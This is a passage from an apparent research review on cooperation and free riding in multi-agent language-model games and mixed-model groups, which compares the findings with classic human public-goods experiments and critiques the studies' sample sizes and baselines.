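where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, is 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. If the other user earned 0.1 more, the probability rises only to 52.5%, and if the other earned 0.1 less, it falls to 47.5%. Such small differences add up over the 2,000 generations of a run. Random changes of model or prompt, at a rate of 0.25% each, kept any combination from disappearing for good.

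The table shows the average over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs made no difference, about half of the users would be Collective on average. Selection therefore favoured Selfish prompts in every case except the common-pool game in groups of 4. In the collective-risk game, groups of 64 scored 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group scores when nobody ever cooperates.

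In the public goods game with groups of 64, GPT with a Selfish prompt came to make up more than 65% of the population. GPT's Selfish strategies earn barely more than the minimum when they play each other, but they do well while others are still contributing. The Collective share ended far below 40%, the level at which Claude's and GPT's groups had collapsed. Starting with plenty of cooperative agents therefore doesn't protect a population if users can see that selfish ones earn more.

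Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to the all-Collective groups that form there by chance. These results do not seem to require lucky runs of partners, because they hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4. The multiplier also stayed the same in larger groups, as in Großmann and colleagues' experiment, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but 3% in a group of 64.

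The strength of selection (β), or how closely users follow payoffs, mattered more, though large groups did worse at every setting. With β at 0.25, welfare in the public goods game was 71% in groups of 4 and 19% in groups of 64. With β at 4, it was 49% in groups of 4 and 1% in groups of 64.

Welfare could be high even when most users chose a selfish prompt. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, Gemini users made up 84% of the population, split almost evenly between the two prompts. Under stronger selection, users of Gemini with a Selfish prompt made up 87% of the population, and welfare rose to 94%. In this setting, the choice of model mattered more than whether the user had asked for selfishness.

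The simulation also doesn't let users copy individual strategies that deal unusually well with free riders, which could help cooperation. A user who copies "Claude, Collective" receives a strategy drawn at random from that set, not the one that did well. Selection can therefore change only how common each combination is.

### A community whose members can die

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated community called CIVA, where agents compete for resources over 50 or 100 days. Its 25 GPT-4o agents work in three factories and share the output with their co-workers. Each agent uses about one unit of resources per day and dies if it runs out. The factories produce enough for all 25 agents only at full efficiency. Agents can also send messages, give gifts, pay to create new residents, pool money to merge factories, or attack one another. A successful attack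 kills the victim and gives its resources to the attacker.

The researchers changed the agents' prompts to strengthen or remove each of ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as benevolence, power, security and tradition. To remove a value, they gave the agent explicit instructions instead of just leaving the value out. For example, an agent without benevolence was told to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on its own advantage, much like what other studies call a selfish agent.

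When every agent received the same prompt, removing benevolence or security quickly caused the population to collapse, and strengthening the desire for power kept it low. Removing tradition led to early growth. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents that received the prompt for benevolence, tradition or power, testing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They mainly measured the average population over the run as a fraction of the starting population. They report abrupt changes when about 25% of the agents lacked benevolence and when about 75% had a stronger desire for power.

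These thresholds rest on little data. The researchers used 15 agents for this part of the study instead of 25, and ran only three simulations at each share. They varied the share in steps of 25 percentage points, so a change "near 25%" could lie almost anywhere between 0% and 50%. The paper's descriptions also differ. Its appendix puts the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition near 50%, and it describes the population as already approaching zero when about half of the agents sought power.

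The shares are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues define them as the probability that each agent receives the prompt. If they assigned prompts independently, a 25% probability would usually mean that two to six of 15 agents received it, or 13% to 40% of the group. Three runs at the same nominal share could therefore have had quite different mixes.

When all the agents had a prompt to value benevolence, the average population was nearly twice as high as when 75% did. If population rose linearly with the share of prompted agents, the 75% groups would have had at least three-quarters of the population of the all-benevolent groups, rather than slightly more than half. This could suggest a strong interaction effect, but chance may explain much of the difference, since there were only three runs per share. The other 25% were ordinary GPT-4o agents, and GPT-4o scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence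 on a questionnaire without any value prompt, compared with 5.9 with one. It would be surprising if a quarter of such agents did so much damage.

A separate analysis gives a better reason to expect sudden collapses. Zhang and colleagues started communities at six sizes, from 3 to 33 agents, and estimated whether a population of each size tends to grow or shrink. They found a stable size to which communities return, and a lower size below which they tend to die out. These sizes were 19 residents apart under normal conditions, but only 5.4 apart when about half of the agents rejected benevolence. A community with the smaller gap might look healthy for a long time and then collapse after losing a few more members than usual, even if its share of selfish agents had not changed just beforehand.

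Making agents less interested in power did not reliably help. When about half of them rejected power, the distance between the two sizes also shrank, to 11.2. In one run, the agents enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand, and the population declined. Zhang and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns in their other experiments with a Mistral model, but warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

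### Altruistic, selfish and half-and-half populations

More altruism can also be harmful when agents have to take enough for themselves to survive. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed populations fishing from a shared lake. Each agent's catch depends on its effort and on how many fish are left, and it must eat a fixed amount each round. Agents can punish one another, learn from those who do well, and vote on a common fishing rule. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone or an agent starves.

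The researchers first used ten simple programmed agents and ran each condition 100 times. In the harsh environment, the fish grew back slowly, so a lake that can hold 100 fish could support a catch of at most 5 per round without the stock shrinking. The altruists did best there because they took less and kept the stock alive. In the rich environment, the lake could support a catch of 15 per round, but some altruists took too little to survive.

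Mixed populations did best in the rich environment. The researchers attribute this to the variety of starting strategies. Some agents were already fishing at close to the right level, and others copied them because they were doing well. The copying probably mattered, because balancing greedy agents against restrained ones might keep the total catch at a good level but would not save an altruist that catches too little to eat.

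Language-model agents did not show this advantage consistently. They began with norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They could read about how others had fared, but they did not directly copy a successful agent's strategy as the programmed agents did. The researchers think this kept them closer to their starting norms. A more varied population gains little if its members do not adopt the better strategies.

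The results also varied between the seven language models. In the harsh environment, altruistic populations lasted longer with the larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, while the smaller models failed early regardless of their starting norm. In the rich environment, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time there, compared with 2% for the mix of altruistic and selfish agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds per run.

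The study tested only three mixes, too few to show whether a decline is gradual or sudden. The mix also describes only how the agents started. Voting gave every population a common rule after the first round, so agents with opposite starting norms could soon be following the same one. This may be why the starting mix mattered so little, and a common rule could even help selfish populations. In a version with voting but no information about others' success, populations that started selfish survived for 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 across all starting mixes.

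### Committed minorities and conventions

The sharpest thresholds come from experiments in which agents only need to agree on a name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents played a naming game, usually in populations of 24 copies of one language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five interactions and did not know that they belonged to a larger population. The populations still settled on a single name, in most models within 15 population rounds.

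The researchers then took populations that had agreed on one of two names and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other. They counted the convention as changed when 95% of recent interactions were successful again. The whole population switched once the minority reached a critical mass, but with a smaller minority the other agents mostly kept the old name.

A committed minority can get a population to adopt a new name because agents see only a few recent interactions. An agent that knew how common each name was would do best to switch only when more than half of its partners used the new one. But if a quarter of the population is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, about 10% of the ordinary agents will have met mostly committed partners in their last five interactions. If these agents switch, others meet the new name more often, and some of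 them switch too.

The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama-2-70b (16 agents out of 24). The size of this range is not due to the models alone, because the population sizes differed, the Llama-3-70B agents remembered only three interactions, and the researchers used a different procedure to find the threshold for Llama-3-70B.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depends largely on which name the population already uses. A model with no initial preference between two names can come to favour one as its agents interact. For example, Llama-3.1-70B agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while agents that had failed in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this one make M the stronger convention. Overturning the stronger name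 takes a larger minority, and Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the weaker one without any committed agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested what predicts critical mass, using four other open models and several kinds of names, including emotion words, colours and shapes. Critical mass depends on the model, the old name and the new name. It also depends on population size, but only up to a point. In small populations, chance encounters can make the result vary considerably from run to run. In large ones, the critical mass settles at a stable value, which the researchers calculated with a mathematical model they had checked against simulations. The table shows three pairs of emotion words for a DeepSeek model.

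| Pair of names | Critical mass in the easier direction | Critical mass in the harder direction |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3% | more than 63% |
| Second pair | 21% | 29% |
| Third pair | none needed | change impossible |

A population can therefore be easy to move from one name to another but very hard to move back. No single critical mass applies to AI agents in general, or even to one model. A test with one pair of names would be weak evidence of how firmly the same population holds to another convention.

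A change of convention is much weaker evidence of fragility than a collapse of cooperation. The names are equally good, so a population loses nothing once everyone has switched, whereas a group that switches from contributing to free riding in a public goods game ends up worse off. Coordination suffers more when the minority is too small to persuade the others. If 6 of 24 agents insist on a new name and the others keep the old one, about 39% of interactions fail, but none fail once a slightly larger minority has persuaded everyone.

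The incentives also differ. A new convention usually needs a critical mass because agents gain by doing what most of their partners do. Free riding doesn't, because an agent in a one-round public goods game earns more by free riding even if everyone else contributes.

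## Groups made of different language models

Mixing can also raise cooperation. In a study by Seyedin and colleagues, copies of Qwen Plus contributed nothing when they played only with one another, but Qwen gave 19 of its 20 tokens per round in groups with four other models. The agents in the mixed groups could also send messages, and they had a manager who could punish them. Measuring how much of the change came from mixing would require uniform groups that played under the same conditions.

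Willis and colleagues mixed Collective and Selfish prompts within one model. Here, all the agents are told to maximise their own earnings, and only the underlying model differs.

### Six models in one public goods game

Five agents play for 20 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier is 1.6, so a contributed token returns 0.32 to the giver. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Agents know one another only by number. Under full communication, each agent can send one public and one private message before contributing.

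In some conditions, the agents elect a manager from among themselves every five rounds. Workers see only the group's total contribution, while the manager sees what each agent gave. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, so 5 tokens of punishment are enough to make free riding unprofitable. The manager has a similar budget for rewards and pays for both out of its own earnings.

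The table shows the uniform groups without a manager. As before, the cooperation rate counts any contribution above zero.

| Model | Cooperation rate, no messages | Mean contribution, no messages | Cooperation rate, full communication | Mean contribution, full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 | 93% | 18.5 |
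| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.4 | 100% | 15.1 |
| Grok | 16% | 1.5 | 95% | 19.0 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0.0 | 62% | 5.7 |

Letting agents talk more than doubled the average contribution, from 7.0 to 14.7 tokens, even without mixing models. Most of this gain came from public messages. When agents could send only private messages, the average cooperation rate was 70%, compared with 92% for public messages, and the rate in Gemini's groups fell to 31.5%.

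These figures are less precise than they look. Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition without messages in two separate experiments. DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time in one and 97% in the other, Gemini 96% and 55.5%, and Grok 16% and 4.5%. The researchers planned five games per condition but ran only two for some, including the mixed groups without a manager.

### Mixed groups without a manager

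Seyedin and colleagues formed six mixed groups by leaving out one model at a time. They also grouped one Qwen agent with four Claude agents. All of these groups had full communication, so they should be compared with the average of the uniform groups that also had full communication. The paper does not make this comparison, but its tables contain the necessary numbers.

| Group | Cooperation rate, baseline | Cooperation rate, actual | Mean contribution, baseline | Mean contribution, actual |
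|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but Qwen | 98% | 99.5% | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| All but Gemini | 91% | 90% | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| All but DeepSeek | 90% | 86.5% | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| All but Grok | 91% | 85.5% | 13.8 | 17.1 |
| All but GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| All but Claude | 90% | 80.5% | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Four Claude, one Qwen | 92% | 99.5% | 17.1 | 19.5 |

Across the six groups that leave out one model, the cooperation rate averages 88%, against a baseline of 92%, and the mean contribution averages 15.1 tokens, against 14.7. Mixing therefore made agents slightly more likely to give nothing but did not lower the total they gave. Comparing the mixed groups with the uniform groups that could not talk would make mixing seem to double contributions, but nearly all of that increase would be due to talking.

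Cooperation rate and average contribution differ most in the group without Grok, which cooperated less often than its baseline but gave 3.3 tokens more. Its agents contributed in 85.5% of cases and gave 17.1 tokens on average, so they gave all 20 whenever they contributed, as did agents in the group without GPT-4o. In groups made up only of GPT-4o agents, GPT-4o gives 10 tokens with or without full communication, so it must have doubled its contributions in the group without Grok. The cooperation rate does not show this increase because GPT-4o's rate was already 100%.

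The agents seem to have used their messages to agree on an amount. Uniform groups settled on about 10 tokens with GPT-4o, 15 with DeepSeek and nearly 20 with Claude. A mixed group that settles on 20 will beat its baseline, and one that settles on 12 or 13 may fall below it. With only two games per group, chance may have decided whether a mixed group beat its baseline.

The group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent gives the clearest sign that an agent's groupmates can improve its behaviour. Assuming the Claude agents gave as much as usual, Qwen gave about 18 tokens per round, three times what it gave in all-Qwen groups with full communication. The interaction effect on the collaboration score is about +0.12. Qwen kept up its contributions through all 20 rounds.

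Qwen sustained its contributions less well in the four groups that also contained Grok. In all four, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20, much as the matching model would predict for agents that react to each other. An average over 20 rounds understates this decline, and a longer game might have ended with lower totals. Grok was probably responding to Qwen, since it had given 19 tokens per round in groups made up only of Grok with the same messages, and its contributions declined only modestly in the group without Qwen.

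Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can withstand one defector but not two. Their conclusion fits the decline but not the cooperation rates, since the group without Grok had only one defector, Qwen, and its cooperation rate still fell to 85.5%. Grok is also an odd choice of second defector, because it free rides mainly when it cannot communicate.

### Mixed groups with a manager

With an elected manager, all six mixed groups reached a cooperation rate of 99% to 100% and gave between 14.9 and 19.9 tokens on average. Without a manager, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five groups containing Qwen and half a point lower in the group without it. These differences measure the effect of removing the manager, not of mixing models. Each group played only two games of 20 rounds, so a single agent that gave nothing throughout one game would account for 10 points.

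The estimated effect of mixing under a manager depends on how often Qwen agents cooperate in managed all-Qwen groups, which varied between two experiments in the paper. In one, these groups cooperated 56% to 76% of the time, depending on how they chose the manager. In the other, where the prompt also described the other players as humans or AI systems, they cooperated 88.5% to 96.5% of the time. The baseline for a mixed group with one Qwen agent is therefore between about 91% and 99%, and mixing raised cooperation by at most about 9 points.

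Which model manages the group also matters. When Seyedin and colleagues made Qwen the permanent manager of four Claude agents, the cooperation rate was 100%, but the mean contribution was only 10 tokens. The same five agents without a manager gave a mean of 19.5. Claude agents under a Grok manager gave 19.9, so having a manager from another model family did not in itself lower contributions. Qwen agents under a Claude manager cooperated 92.5% of the time and gave 18.4 tokens. These results also come from two games per arrangement, but the differences in contributions are large.

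Same-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did in 4 of 48, all between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues infer that groups need diversity to hold their leaders to account. But if the four changes had been spread at random across all 75 elections, there would be a 16% chance that none fell in same-model groups. A sitting manager could also vote for itself, and votes against it were usually split among several candidates, which favours the incumbent in any group. Keeping a manager is also not a failure if the group is already contributing nearly everything.

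### Do the agents respond to one another?

Mixing models can have an effect of its own only if agents respond to the other agents in their group. Huynh and colleagues tested this in their threshold game with scripted partners. Some partners never contributed, some always contributed the fair share of 2 units per round, and some always contributed 4. The table shows how much each model contributed over the whole game, where the fair share is 20 units.

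| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

The first four models clearly respond to the type of partner, which explains 69% to 92% of the variation in what they pay. The risk of catastrophe, including its interaction with partner type, explains at most 5%. For a player that always chose the most profitable response, risk would explain half of the variation.

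Claude, Gemini and GPT paid most when their partners paid a fair share, and less when the partners paid either nothing or the maximum, so they are not conditional cooperators in the usual sense. This pattern partly makes sense, because a payment is useless both when the others will reach the target anyway and when the group cannot reach it. When its partners never paid, Qwen paid 12 units after the target was already out of reach. The running total was not displayed, so Qwen may have added up the earlier payments incorrectly.

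Grok hardly responded to its partners. It opened with 2 or 4 units about equally often, before it knew anything about them, and then mostly repeated that amount. Its first move explains 74% of the variation in what it paid.

The same differences appeared when real models replaced the scripts. As the number of Grok agents in a group of six rose from one to five, GPT's contributions fell from 18.7 units to 10.5, Gemini's from 19.5 to 14.6 and Claude's from 20.9 to 16.1. Almost all of the reduction by Claude and Gemini came after the group had reached its target, so it did no harm. GPT mostly cut its contributions before that point, leaving Grok to make up the difference.

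Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, studied responses in much larger groups. They placed about 600 agents on a network, where each repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect with all its neighbours at once. An agent earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour if it also cooperated and 10 if it defected. It earned nothing from neighbours that defected. The prompts called the two choices GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

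Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the same network. The researchers chose Llama 4 for their main runs because its average came closest to that of people in an earlier experiment. Its agents responded to how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, often more strongly than people did. On a regular grid, after defecting, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Individual cooperation rates on the grid also varied less among the Llama agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among people (0.17).

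The researchers then replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random. This brought some patterns closer to the human data, such as the round-to-round changes in cooperation on fixed networks, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's. The comparison measures how closely a mixed population resembles people. Testing whether mixing changed cooperation would require a different baseline, which on the grid would be 33%, because Llama agents cooperated 29% of the time among themselves and random agents cooperate half the time. The random agents also allow only a limited test of mutual influence, because other agents can't affect their choices.

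### When one different model changes the result

In Huynh and colleagues' threshold game, adding one Qwen3-235B agent to five Gemini agents can leave the group just short of the 120-unit target, even if no agent adapts to the others. The next table extends this calculation from the first section to the other models. It compares the total each group would contribute if every agent gave its usual amount with how often the group actually reached the target. Groups made only of Qwen agents never reached it in 60 games at the same risk levels.

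| Other model | Success alone | Expected total, five with one Qwen | Games reaching target | Expected total, one with five Qwen | Games reaching target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 123 | 30 of 30 | 113 | 7 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 118 | 11 of 30 | 112 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 118 | 9 of 30 | 112 | 1 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 194 | 30 of 30 | 127 | 25 of 30 |

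Groups succeeded in most games whenever the expected total was above 120, and failed in most games whenever it was below. Adding one Grok agent raised the success rate of Qwen's groups from zero to 83%. Grok may have done so without improving the other agents' behaviour, because it usually contributes about 15 units more than its fair share, and five Qwen agents fall short by only about 8. Claude's groups could include a Qwen agent and still succeed because, unlike Gemini's, they usually contribute slightly more than they need to.

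One pairing did worse than this arithmetic predicts. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna reached the target in 78% of games, but success fell to 53% when one GPT agent was replaced with Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Claude usually contributes slightly more. The GPT agents may have responded to Claude's extra contributions by cutting their own too much. A single GPT agent among five Claude agents contributed 18.1 units, compared with 20 in all-GPT groups. Huynh and colleagues tested ten pairs in five proportions each, so some surprising results are likely by chance. Still, this one shows how a more generous member could harm a group if the others adapt to it imperfectly.

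Mixing models most clearly harms cooperation in games between two agents. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models of different sizes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with one another, while a model with 8 billion mostly defected. If each model had behaved as it did when paired with similar models, a pair made up of the small model and a larger one would have cooperated about half the time. Instead, every such pair ended up in mutual defection, because the larger model responded to defection by defecting. The interaction effect is therefore close to −0.5, the largest possible fall from that baseline. The fall was smaller when the models reasoned step by step before choosing, though results then varied considerably between runs.

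The larger model's response is sensible for the model itself, since cooperating with a constant defector only loses points. It also shows why a two-player game is a severe test. An agent paired with a defector has no one else to cooperate with, whereas each Claude agent in Seyedin and colleagues' groups had four partners, only one of which was Qwen.

Models can also keep cooperating at very different rates when they play together. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), several models played with their neighbours in a shared network. Mistral cooperated 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of network, while Phi3 cooperated 28% to 37% of the time.

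### Tests with unfamiliar partners

A developer usually cannot know which other agents its agents will encounter. The 2024 Concordia Contest tested agents for this situation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for agents from 25 teams. The agents played characters in five kinds of story, such as workers deciding whether to strike, merchants haggling over fruit, or friends who each prefer a different pub but want to spend the evening together.

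Teams could practise on public versions of these stories, but the final test used new stories and new partners. In a "resident" test, copies of the team's agent formed the majority, alongside a few of the organisers' agents, and had to keep cooperation going when these outsiders arrived. In a "visitor" test, the proportions were reversed, and the team's agent had to work out how the majority already cooperated. Some partners were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

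The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational agent" the organisers used for comparison. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in stories that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

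These skills would matter in a mixed group, where an agent may have to persuade a free rider to cooperate or notice an unfamiliar rule. But the low scores don't show that unfamiliar partners caused the difficulty, because the test also changed the story. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice, perhaps because the teams had tuned them too closely to the practice stories. A fair comparison would also test each agent with copies of itself in the same new story.

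All the contestants used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They differed in the code around it, which managed memory, planning and the like. The contest is therefore evidence about agents with different designs rather than different models. Some failures, such as losing track of the task, may reflect the limits of Gemma 2.

### Why a result may not carry over to newer models

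A model's brand is a poor guide to how its next version will behave. Grok 3 gave less than a tenth of its tokens when it played with other Grok 3 agents and could not send messages. Grok 4.20 gave almost everything in the threshold game, even when Huynh and colleagues told it that only its own payoff mattered and there was no risk to avert. The difference between the games may explain part of this contrast, but a developer who expected Grok 4.20 to free ride based on the first study would have been badly wrong in the second.

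Changing a prompt slightly can matter as much as changing the model. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt contains two hints at an equal split. When they deleted the hints, Gemini still paid 20 units, but Qwen's average payment rose from 18 to 35. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent should then pay about 135 units instead of 118, so a group that usually fails should easily succeed. When told that only its own payoff mattered, Qwen paid just 8 units. The researchers did not run mixed groups with these prompts, so the totals are only predictions, but any claim that Qwen makes Gemini's groups fail clearly depends on the prompt's wording.

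More capable models may also have a lower baseline of cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in every possible match-up and found that all of them, large or small, defected throughout ordinary social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The models mostly gave self-interest as their reason. If every model defects both with its own kind and with others, the composition baseline and the actual score are both zero, so mixing has no cooperation to reduce. Mixing then matters only once something else sustains cooperation. The mechanisms tested in *CoopEval* differed greatly in how well they sustained cooperation in mixed populations, and Huynh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that cooperation based on repeated play weakens when the players differ.

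Not every new model defects. Huynh and colleagues also tested recent models, and most contributed their share. Seyedin and colleagues' agents often cooperated too, although they were prompted to maximise their own earnings. The studies used different games, prompts and models, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results is due to the models.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Huynh and colleagues needed 1,500 games to test the ten possible pairs of five models, in five proportions and at three levels of risk. Adding a sixth model would require another 750 games, and testing three models at once or rewording the prompt would require still more. Willis and colleagues suggest inexpensive checks on each model before deployment, because a model that ranks highly on standard tests can still destabilise a group.

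Measuring how one model responds to a range of scripted partners would be a good start, since the amount of testing doesn't grow with the number of other models. In such tests, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its payments more than any other model when others were generous, and it also cut them beside Grok. But the tests would have predicted Qwen's behavior poorly, since it paid 30 units beside scripted partners that always paid nothing and only about 20 beside most real models. Few real partners are as extreme as the scripted ones, so the most useful set of scripts would include partners that pay slightly too little or slightly too much.

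## What experiments with people show about mixed groups

Economists have studied mixed groups of people for decades, and their experiments are often better controlled than those with AI agents. The experimenters usually pay participants according to the game's outcome and check that everyone understands the rules. Some also measure how cooperative each person is before forming the groups, so they can compare groups of similarly cooperative people with random groups.

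### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table. Each student had 20 tokens and belonged to a group of four. The table listed every average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20, and the students wrote down what they would give in each case. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money.

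Conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, made up 55% of the students. Free riders, who wrote zero in every row, made up 23%. Another 12% gave more as others gave more up to a point and then gave less, and the remaining 10% fitted no category. People who received a sham treatment in a later brain-stimulation experiment, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, split similarly, with 53.6% conditional cooperators and 21.4% free riders.

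The types are less distinct outside the laboratory. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found that members who mostly benefited from others' help still gave some, and that many members switched roles from one order to the next.

Researchers can give a language model the same table. In the threshold game of Huynh and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and GPT resembled the 12%: they contributed most when their partners contributed a fair share, and less when their partners contributed more or nothing. But unlike the students, who kept whatever they did not contribute, a language model gives up nothing by contributing. Its answers may reflect what it has read about such games more than what it would do if it had something to lose.

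### Predicting a group's contributions from its members

If people have stable types, a group's contributions should depend on which types it contains. Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, tested this with 84 students at the University of Arizona. Students played in groups of four, each with 50 tokens, and the multiplier was 2. They took turns seeing the group's current total and revising their own contributions. Each game stopped without warning, and only the contributions at that moment counted. Students then moved to new groups, and each played at least seven games.

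Houser and Kurzban used the first seven games to classify 63% of the students as conditional cooperators, 20% as free riders and 13% as cooperators, who gave a lot whatever the others did. They then scored each group by adding 0 for a free rider, 1 for a conditional cooperator and 2 for a cooperator. On average, a group's final contribution, out of a possible 200 tokens, was close to

final contribution = 11 + 21 × group score

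In later games, which they had not used to classify anyone, the relationship was nearly the same.

The result shows that composition matters, but not whether mixing has an effect of its own. According to the formula, four free riders would give 11 tokens, four cooperators 179, and two of each 95, the average of the other two figures. Any straight line gives this average because it includes no interaction effect, so fitting one cannot show whether mixed groups fall below it. The ends of the line are also extrapolations, because no group happened to consist entirely of free riders or entirely of cooperators.

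*Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans* (Kurzban and Houser, 2005) reports that the types earned about the same on average, and concludes that the population is in a stable balance of types. In the theory described earlier, unconditional contributors in random groups always earn less than free riders. In these experiments, most people could cut their contributions when they met a free rider, which may have removed the free riders' advantage.

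The free riders also changed with experience. In the first seven games, they gave about 0.23 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average. In later games, this rose to 0.87, although they still contributed less than their partners. A scripted refuser can't change in this way, and a language-model agent probably won't either unless its prompt includes a record of its past games.

### Sorting people by how much they give

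Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, compared groups sorted by contribution with groups formed at random, which Houser and Kurzban could not do. Most of their 231 students first played a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.8. In some sessions, the researchers then ranked everyone by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. In other sessions, they formed groups at random, and some of these sessions skipped the single round. All groups then played ten rounds.

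The table shows the results for sorted groups that could not punish. The figure for the lowest third over ten rounds can be calculated from the other averages.

| Third of the sorted groups | Contribution in the single round | Average over the next ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 18.1 | 18.4 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Lowest | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| All sorted groups | 9.7 | 13.9 |

Random groups gave only 9.5 tokens on average. If they contained a similar range of people to the sorted groups, their composition baseline is the sorted groups' 13.9 tokens, and mixing people lowered the collaboration score from 0.70 to 0.48, an interaction effect of about −0.22. By contrast, mixing stories among Großmann and colleagues' Llama agents had an average effect close to zero.

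However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of having cooperative partners from the effect of knowing about them in advance. The sorted students knew that the researchers had grouped them with people like themselves, and they saw what their new partners had given in the first round. In random groups, seeing partners' past contributions made no detectable difference to cooperation. Gächter and Thöni suggest sorting people without telling them, and they cite two earlier experiments in which secret sorting also seemed to help.

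Researchers could easily test AI agents both with and without information about their partners, since that information can be put in the prompt. Großmann and colleagues' agents knew nothing about one another's stories. If most of the effect in people came from knowing about their partners, these agents were unlikely to reproduce it.

To the researchers' surprise, people who had given almost nothing in the single round gave 8.3 tokens when grouped together, though their cooperation collapsed by the last round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these people realised there was nobody to exploit and that they could earn more only by cooperating. Großmann and colleagues' self-interested agents similarly gave much more among their own kind than among generous partners. The explanation can't be quite the same for them, because they had to infer what their partners were like from the group's total.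 Gächter and Thöni's explanation also requires a player that wants to earn more, and prompting an agent to "maximise your reward" may or may not create one.

In other sessions, players could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Average contributions in random groups rose from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens. The most cooperative sorted groups barely used punishment and did just as well without it. Sorted groups of low contributors punished the most but gave only 8.8 tokens, whereas even the least cooperative third of the random groups gave 14.1. Punishment seems to work better on free riders when some of the people around them are cooperative.

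### Why contributions fall with few free riders

Contributions in random groups usually decline over time, and Fischbacher and Gächter found a cause other than free riders. The same 140 students played ten rounds, either before or after filling in their tables. The groups were reshuffled each round, and the students said each time what they expected the others to give. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.64 per round.

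Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated players with different habits. Players who matched their expectations exactly kept giving about 8 tokens, because expectations did not fall until contributions did. Players who followed the students' own tables gave less and less, much as the real students had. Most conditional cooperators match others only in part. The average table comes close to the rule

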